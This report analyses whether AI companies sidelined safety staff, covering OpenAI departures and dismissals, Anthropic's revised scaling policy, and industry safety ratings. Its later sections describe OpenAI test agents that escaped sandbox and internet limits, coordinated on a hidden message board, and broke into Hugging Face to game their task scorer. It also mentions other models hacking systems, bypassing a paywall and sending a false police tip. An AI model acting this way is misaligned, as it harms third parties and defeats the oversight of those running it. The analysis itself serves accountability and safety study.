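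Both sides could be telling the truth, because an employee can follow the usual practice in good faith and still break a written rule. Korbak and colleagues admit that OpenAI was writing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and they defend their conduct by the norms of that period. To find out whether OpenAI used the rules as a pretext, an investigator would need the policies in force at the time, the messages, and a comparison with employees outside the safety teams who had shared similar material. If those employees got only a warning for the same conduct, the researchers' case would be much stronger.

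Korbak said that OpenAI called him to a meeting with its head of safety, who told him that they no longer trusted him. Her role makes it hard to explain the dismissals simply as product managers getting rid of safety staff. Outsiders cannot tell whether she was under pressure from above or enforcing rules that protect the safety work. Such rules matter because outside evaluators are unlikely to get sensitive access if staff mishandle secrets.

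The effect of the dismissals on other staff depends less on OpenAI's motives. Korbak and two other dismissed employees warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. If employees don't know which conversations could get them fired, the cautious ones will have fewer. Safety teams then lose information even if every dismissal was justified. The three had just lost their jobs, so they are not neutral sources on how their former colleagues feel, but the mechanism they describe is plausible, and a clear written policy would be a simple remedy.

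They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR among its first embedded outside assessors.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay about the limits of trial and error in making AI safe, so it would be wrong to count him, Korbak, Wang and Balesni all as safety staff whom OpenAI pushed out. The dispute with the other three is about what they did with confidential information, which OpenAI's records could settle. Robinson's essay is about the company's whole approach, and readers can judge his argument without knowing who broke which rule.

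### What the departures show

Executives outside safety have also left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Altman's top deputy, the longtime chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer had all left within a month that summer, while the company prepared for an expected stock-market listing. A reorganisation that removed safety leaders in the same summer may therefore have had little to do with safety.

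The departures of 2024 are harder to explain as ordinary turnover. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. Kokotajlo, the source of the estimate, said their number had fallen from about 30 to 16. With annual turnover of 20%, a group of 30 would lose about six people in a year, not 14 in several months. But the estimate comes from one critic who had already resigned, and it depends on whom he counted.

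The accounts of people who left are better evidence than the number who left. William Saunders, a research engineer on Superalignment, resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o launch, and later described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. Leike left three months later and also said that products came before safety. Their two accounts are more convincing than one would be, but Leike had led the team Saunders worked on, so they may have influenced each other's views.

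Critics of the people who leave OpenAI point out that many of them join or found rival companies. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his public criticism, and Sutskever founded his own AI company in June 2024. Someone who works for a rival benefits when OpenAI looks careless. Also, a person who thought building powerful AI was intolerably dangerous would presumably not build it elsewhere.

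The first part of this criticism is a good reason to look for other evidence, and there is some for the computing pledge. Several of Kahn's anonymous sources feared losing their jobs, so they presumably still worked at OpenAI and had no rival to promote. Also, not everyone who left joined a competitor. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, and Brundage moved to independent policy work.

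The second part is wrong about what most of the people who left claimed. Leike said that OpenAI was building advanced AI without enough care, not that nobody should build it. Joining a company he thought more careful is consistent with that view. His move to Anthropic suggests that he saw a real difference between the two companies, but it is not evidence that he considered Anthropic safe.

Many worried people have also stayed. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A researcher who stays can still object to the next launch, and one who moves to a rival takes their knowledge along, so the field keeps it. But if safety researchers keep moving to the companies they consider most careful, the least careful company will have the fewest people left to find its mistakes.

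## Other AI companies: changed commitments, closed teams and outside ratings

Anthropic has presented itself as the more careful company since its founders left OpenAI. If Anthropic has also weakened its safety commitments, that is evidence that what happened at OpenAI was due to pressures on the whole industry rather than the personalities there.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy made if-then promises. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic defined the early sets in detail but left those for much more capable models largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

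Anthropic's policy got its force from a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", as the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes it. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with promises that depend on what Anthropic's rivals do.

Suppose that Anthropic has built a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that its dangers are under control:

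| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Stop | Delay, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, can control the dangers | Stop | Delay until Anthropic's protections are as good as theirs |
| At least one is close and has weak protections | Stop | No promise to delay |
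| Not enough to tell | Stop | Anthropic uses its best judgement |

"Highly capable" here covers only models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. For weaker models, Anthropic says in version 3.0 that it will keep or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but the section on competitors contains no promise to delay these models.

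The change also moved the burden of proof. Anthropic used to need adequate safeguards before it could continue. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or that all of them are careful. AI companies guard this information closely, so the evidence will often be unclear, and when it is, Anthropic no longer has to stop. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the July version still has an appendix on competitors.

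### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic wrote that its danger thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available.

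This is a real problem, but by itself it is an argument for caution, and Anthropic had responded by adding safeguards whenever it was unsure. The case for dropping the promise therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's other two reasons, which were that governments had been slow to regulate AI and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards the old policy would eventually have required. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

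Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Gan's model of three racing companies only partly supports this. In the model, the risk of catastrophe still fell when one company slowed down alone, though much less than under a common rule. But the model does not include the safety research that a leading company might do, which Anthropic thinks is a large part of what would be lost in a pause.

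Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and that the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 had been a reasonable burden. So it gave up the promise before the promise became hard to keep. Anthropic could reply that withdrawing a promise early is more honest than breaking it later or defining the missing safeguards so loosely that any model would pass. It wrote that it had considered loose definitions and rejected them as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

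Version 3.0 took away a rule that the safety function could have used to stop a model, but it also gave outsiders more information. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in certain cases outside experts have to review it. The rules that protect staff changed little. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use exit agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, which OpenAI's old agreements could do.

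Anthropic also replaced some fixed requirements with public goals. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is good evidence that the company is still investing in safety, although it chose the goal and judged the result itself.

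### What the critics say

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the old policy with improving safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies. But he thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing a model and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. This matters for the influence of safety staff because an employee who can point to a rule does not need to win an argument with the chief executive.

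The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. If this circle exists, Anthropic did not start it, because OpenAI had given itself a similar way out of its commitments in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did.

In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, complains instead that Anthropic's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do. If she is right, Anthropic's old promise never protected people as well as its defenders now remember.

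The criticism grew much louder in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

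Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists the Center's three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The policy documents confirm that Anthropic dropped the promise, but the statement's claim that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because Anthropic published the new text with a long explanation. The lobbying charge is more disputed. Anthropic says it has championed laws requiring AI companies to be open about their safety work.

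The signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they cannot all want the same thing from Anthropic. Their number shows how widely people distrust the company, but few of them could have seen how it makes decisions. Some also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to work on protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei had argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and on whether they are willing or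 required to hold a model back.

The delay is evidence against the idea that Anthropic will now release anything to keep up. But it was the chief executive's decision rather than a commitment, so the chief executive could also decide to end it.

### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy took effect. Most of his public letter was about his own plans and the state of the world, which he said was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI. But he also wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

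That remark is the only part of the letter relevant to marginalisation. Sharma did not say who applied the pressure or which decision it had changed, and he said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. He did not claim that Anthropic had overruled his team.

Jacob Coxon was more direct when he resigned on 8 September. After three years of doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Neither company immediately responded to Huamani. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

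Coxon's statement is useful testimony about competition because he had worked at both companies, but it is much weaker evidence that safety staff had lost influence. Hopkins (2026) says in a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. Safety staff are supposed to check the work of people in that role, so he would have seen how fast his colleagues were moving, but perhaps not what happened to the safety team's warnings.

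Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Hopkins identifies one of them as Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research. A senior safety researcher is unlikely to have publicly agreed with such a serious accusation if he thought he would lose his job for it. This suggests that people at Anthropic could speak fairly freely, at least in September 2026, but it does not show that anyone with the power to slow the company down was listening.

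### How Google, Microsoft and Meta treated their ethics teams

Large technology companies had disputes over their ethics teams before the race to sell chatbots began. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research.

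Two months later, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said that she had moved confidential documents out of the company. OpenAI also cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. In both disputes the rule may have been reasonable, but outsiders could not tell whether the company would have enforced it as strictly against an employee who criticized it less.

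The clearest link between competition and team cuts comes from Microsoft. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team. The team had employed about 30 people in 2020, but an earlier reorganisation had reduced it to about seven. In a meeting recording obtained by Platformer, a vice president announced that reorganisation and told staff that Microsoft's top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

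A manager's explanation at the time of a decision is better evidence than a former employee's later account. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI and that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its principles. Both accounts can be true, because the office wrote general rules while the Ethics and Society team had helped designers apply them to particular products.

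Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of its members moved to the group that built generative AI products, where Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI. OpenAI later made the same argument for putting safety staff inside research. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had no existing ethics team to close, but Musk had cut Twitter's team that studied harmful algorithms soon after he bought the company in 2022. That team's former head, Rumman Chowdhury, is one of the signers of the statement against Anthropic.

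These teams worked mainly on bias, privacy and other present harms, so their history is not direct evidence about catastrophic risk, but it does show that companies were willing to disperse staff whose role was only advisory. Google's disputes began two years before ChatGPT was released, so competition over chatbots cannot explain all of these events.

### Safety practice since 2025

By 2025 the main public test of a company's safety work was whether it published a safety report with each new model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. Google said the first version was only an experimental release. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August, after researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. A report published after a launch can still inform customers, but outsiders cannot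 use it to argue against the launch beforehand.

The latest evidence on several companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Max Tegmark founded. Its reviewers found in 2026 that Google DeepMind had improved its safety policy by covering manipulation, models with the wrong goals, and the use of models inside the company. But it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its policy. Even if it has, the policy may not give anyone that power.

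Google DeepMind also disclosed that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last safety tests and the release, and had left them out of the published summary. The changes may well have been harmless, but outsiders had to ask to learn that the released model differed slightly from the tested one.

Meta improved its published policy, and the institute's reviewers praised the policy's analysis of how disasters might happen. They also noted that the policy gave the board no power over releases, and criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company. Meta told the institute that it had substantially implemented the policy.

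The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI has published danger thresholds, but no procedure connects them to decisions about releases. The company did not answer the institute's questions, though it had in earlier years. xAI could have safety staff it has not disclosed, so this is strong evidence of secrecy but somewhat weaker evidence of neglect.

In the most widespread change, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, according to the institute. Four rivals changed the same kind of promise in the same direction, so a common cause is likely. Competition would explain it well, especially since some of the new promises depend on what competitors do. But the companies may also have learned separately that their thresholds were hard to measure, or copied one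 another's wording.

Axios described an example of how competition limits what one company can achieve by refusing certain uses of its models. Early in 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

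### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute rates AI companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mostly on public documents and also sent the companies 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, and then averaged the six area grades.

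| Company | Overall | Testing for risks | Safety policy | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F | F |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The index does not cover Microsoft. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table, so small differences in grades mean little. The gaps between Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are large enough to take seriously.

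Anthropic's first place is consistent with the statement that it is not a safe company, because the safest of nine companies can still be unsafe. Tegmark, whose institute's experts rated Anthropic above its rivals, also signed that statement. The experts thought that none of the nine had a credible plan for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

Two indicators reward companies for agreeing with the institute. Companies lose credit if they did not answer its questions, or did not endorse a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Both indicators are in the information sharing area. The letter grades for the other five areas still average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta, so these indicators do not explain the companies' ranking.

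Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral's customers can add the safety controls they need, and Mistral considers it risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a fair objection to some of the tests, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a safety policy, since a company can write one whether or not customers can download its models.

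However, the index is a poor measure of whether safety teams are losing influence. The institute cannot check what companies say, and acknowledges that it often cannot tell bad practice from secrecy. Most of the indicators cover published policies, test results and public conduct. A company could halve its safety team's computing power and still get a better grade the next year by publishing a more detailed policy.

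Grades can also change because the index has changed. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four got a lower grade in July 2026, one got a higher one and three stayed the same. This is consistent with a general decline, but the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use.

### Why there are no good figures on staff and spending

No reliable figures exist for comparing AI companies' safety spending or staffing. Five companies answered the institute's survey, which asked how many full-time technical safety staff they had, but only Z.ai gave a number. It said it had more than ten, who worked on immediate product safety such as blocking misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without numbers. OpenAI's list included Preparedness, whose work it divided among other staff a few weeks after the institute published the index.

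Large funding commitments can also be misleading. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit foundation had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and would invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. It did not say how much of the money would go to AI resilience. Money that the foundation gives to outside researchers also may not provide OpenAI's own safety staff with any more chips or testing time.

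Even an accurate headcount would be hard to interpret. In May 2023, Microsoft said nearly 350 of its employees worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. This was about 0.16 percent of its workforce, or about 0.05 percent counting only those who worked on it full-time. Neither percentage is comparable with one from Anthropic, because most Microsoft employees do not build AI models.

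The problem is worse when researchers divide their time. For example, one company with 1,000 researchers might have a separate safety team of 60. Another company of the same size might have a safety team of only 20, but 300 of its other researchers might spend a fifth of their time on safety, which is equivalent to 60 more full-time people. The second company would do a third more safety work, even though the first has three times as many people on its safety team.

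If the first company then broke up its team and moved all 60 people into product groups, where they spent half their time on safety, it would lose half of its safety work. It could still truthfully say that 60 people worked on safety and that nobody had lost a job.

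## The incidents of 2026 and what preceded them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If weakened safety work has already led to a serious failure at an AI company, this is the most likely example. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble for weeks.

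### The break-in

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. Staff had left out some of the protections OpenAI gives its public models, to measure the most the models could do. They meant to keep each agent away from the internet and from the other agents, but the agents got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents used an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release.

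Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway.

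The three researchers worked on site for six days without payment from OpenAI and read or searched about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that they had disclosed any other removal that mattered to their conclusions. A bigger weakness is that they had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

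Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI also did not cover the company's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. They therefore provide good independent evidence of what the agents did, but almost none about whether OpenAI's safety staff had too little influence. OpenAI is the main source on that question.

### Three chances to notice

Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

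On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed an internal system, staff discovered that the agents had taken control of it. The staff shut the system down, repaired it and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to reach the internet and had built a new message board.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI investigated its agents' activity only after another alarm on 19 July. On 20 July, the two companies found that they were probably looking at the same attack.

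OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings had contributed to the incident. The leaders who dealt with the problem on 5 July did not know how important the message board was, although other employees had seen it in May and June. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is more credible than OpenAI's praise for its own safeguards.

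This looks like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. One team had seen the agents communicate, another had investigated an alarm, and a third had repaired the damage. Similarly, NASA staff had the figures on damaged seals before the Challenger accident, but nobody had put them together.

The evidence for normalisation of deviance is weaker, because OpenAI's known reactions became stronger over time. Staff let the test continue in June, interrupted testing in early July, and shut down ExploitGym completely after 19 July. But they seem to have repeatedly treated the agents' behaviour as a computer fault they could fix without asking why the agents were behaving that way.

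### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped.

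If managers understood the danger in June and kept the test running to save time, they knowingly traded safety for speed. If they never heard about the message board, the problem was how information moved through the company. OpenAI's account supports the second version, but the company has a strong legal interest in people believing it.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general's office also claimed that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026).

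It matters when OpenAI learned of the 80 incidents. After July, the company searched millions of records of its models' past work for bad behaviour. If it found most of the incidents in that search, its earlier monitoring was poor, but it doesn't follow that anyone ignored 80 warnings. If staff already knew about 40 of them by June, the state's case would be much stronger. The incidents may also vary a lot in seriousness, and a company that searches more thoroughly will find more of them.

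OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. It pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found.

The first part of this reply is fair for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has published far more about it than companies usually do after a security failure. The state's complaint about secrecy mostly concerns the other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively with the attorney general's office.

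California is seeking a court order against the practices, money for those who suffered losses, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would pay only $200,000. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

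The lawsuit also bears on the claim that AI safety is optional. California argues partly that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. If that argument succeeds, companies could face legal consequences for breaking voluntary promises, though they could respond by promising less.

### Incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

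Other allegations appear in a lawsuit that four advocacy groups prepared against five AI companies in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and that Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. It also cites a report that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health database. Getting past a paywall is much less serious than a break-in lasting several days, so a count of incidents would be a poor measure of which company is more dangerous.

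The incidents at Anthropic support OpenAI's claim that it is not the only company with this problem. They also make it less likely that one company's reorganisations are the whole explanation, because Anthropic had different managers, teams and safety rules. But competition could have led both companies to test powerful agents before either could monitor them well. And even if every company has agents that misbehave, OpenAI still has to explain why its staff did not stop the ones they had noticed.

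### What came first

The order of events rules out some explanations:

| Date | Warnings and incident | Changes to OpenAI's safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment and AGI Readiness |
| February 2026 | | It dissolves Mission Alignment |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | |
| About 26 May | A team notices the messages and the internet access | |
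| 27 June | On-call staff investigate an alarm and let the test continue | |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff repair a system that agents had taken over, and tests restart | |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents get out again and attack Hugging Face | |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, traces the attack to its agents and discloses it | |
| July | | It puts safety and research under one executive |
| End of July | | It reportedly breaks up the Preparedness team |
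| 1 October | | The press reports that it has dismissed three safety researchers |

The reported disbanding of the Preparedness team cannot have caused the break-in, because it came afterward. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* places the decision days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, OpenAI says it kept the team and changed only one leader. Either way, the change could affect how OpenAI handles the next incident.

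The merger of safety and research also came too late to explain how staff handled the warnings in May and June, as did the October dismissals that followed it.

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*), early enough that the closure could have mattered. But the team was a handful of people who promoted the company's mission, so they are unlikely to have been watching agents in a hacking test.

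The end of Superalignment in 2024 is a more plausible distant cause, because that team studied how to control AI more capable than people. Had the team continued, it might have produced better methods for keeping agents within bounds by 2026. However, many of its researchers stayed at OpenAI in other jobs, and two years is a long time in AI research. Nobody has identified a project that ended with the team and would have stopped this attack.

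### Staffing, monitoring and authority before July

The timeline covers only changes that outsiders could see. There are no public figures on how many people at OpenAI were responsible for watching these tests, or whether that number kept up with the number of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone, so a team could have fallen far behind without shrinking.

Before July, OpenAI used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning in many important training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents. The monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI said it had focused on coding agents rather than research work. This gap was serious because the tests involved models that were skilled at hacking and lacked some of their usual protections.

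The incident would fit the critics' chain closely if OpenAI had monitored these tests in 2025 and then stopped to save computing power, but there is no public evidence that it had ever monitored them. The company may have been expanding its monitoring every month, but too slowly to keep up with its models' abilities. That would still be a failure of safety work, possibly caused by competition, but it would not show that safety staff had lost influence they once had.

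The on-call staff's authority is also unclear. OpenAI now plans to specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests its earlier rules were vague. But the people who investigated the June alarm may have had the authority to stop the test and judged that they did not need to.

No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI asked to stop the test and was overruled. This is an important difference from Challenger, where engineers argued against the launch the night before. But OpenAI has not published the staff messages that might contain such an objection, and employees have good reasons not to disclose one during a lawsuit.

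Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he had warned the board about weak security. His account is some evidence that the company had heard criticism of its security before this attack, but a general warning from years earlier does not show that anyone foresaw it.

### Would a stronger team have prevented it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would probably have been enough time to stop the test. But during its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the system it had in early July might have done worse.

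An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. The June alarm worked, but staff let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If this rule had applied in June and the alarm had counted as serious enough, the same staff with the same information might have stopped the test.

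OpenAI had three warnings, so a stronger team would not have needed to be right every time. If the team had a 40 percent chance (a made-up number) of understanding the danger at each warning, and those chances were independent, it would have had a 78 percent chance of understanding at least once (1 − 0.6³). But the chances were probably not independent, because a team that mistook the problem for a software fault in May could easily have made the same mistake in June.

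Understanding the danger might not have been enough either. After staff repaired the system in July, the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. A team that only demanded a better repair might have failed again. To prevent the attack, it would probably have had to keep the tests off or monitor the agents with something that could stop them quickly.

Keeping the tests off also has a drawback for safety, because OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models were and choose suitable protections before releasing them. A safety team might reasonably have wanted the results, so it may have been among those who favoured restarting the tests.

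### Three explanations

One explanation is that OpenAI sidelined its safety staff. Monitoring was missing, authority was unclear, and the restart came only two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, as we would expect if people made the decisions in a hurry. California's allegations about growth also fit this explanation. But all of this could have innocent causes, and the public record contains no request that managers refused, which would be the most direct evidence of sidelining.

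Another is that nobody yet knows how to make such agents reliably stay within bounds. A model rewarded for completing tasks can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed on the message board. An agent trained never to give up had a strong incentive to cheat on them.

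This probably explains most of the agents' misbehaviour, but not why it continued for weeks after staff first saw it. OpenAI also had partial remedies in the instructions and software it uses with ChatGPT. In a test after the incident, these made models more than 100 times less likely to tamper with computer systems during ExploitGym. Using them in July might have spoiled a measurement of the models' full abilities, but it would have made the test much safer.

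The remaining explanation is ordinary poor security. OpenAI relied too much on barriers that could fail together, and it has since added separate layers of protection, which security engineers have recommended for decades. But the agents found flaws in commercial software that were unknown to its maker, and got into Hugging Face, which had its own defences. This attack was therefore harder to defend against than those most companies prepare for.

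CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The best-supported explanation so far seems to be that a technical problem made the agents dangerous, poor security let them out, and slow communication gave them time to act. Sidelining safety teams could still have caused the security and communication failures, for example if managers had refused to pay for better monitoring.

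### What would settle the question

The decisive evidence would be records of what people at OpenAI knew, what they asked for, and who answered:

| Evidence | It would point to sidelined safety staff if | It would point to another cause if |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the team that noticed the agents in May | They asked for a halt or more help, and a manager refused | They thought it was a curiosity, or their report got lost |
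| Requests to monitor these tests | Managers refused them to save time or computing power | Nobody made one, or the monitors were not ready |
| Notes on the June alarm | Staff wanted to stop the test but lacked permission | They had permission and misjudged the danger |
| Approval for the restart on 7 July | Someone cited a deadline or overruled an objection | Safety and security staff agreed that the repair was enough |
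| Budgets since 2023 | Safety and security fell behind the number and power of the agents | They kept pace |

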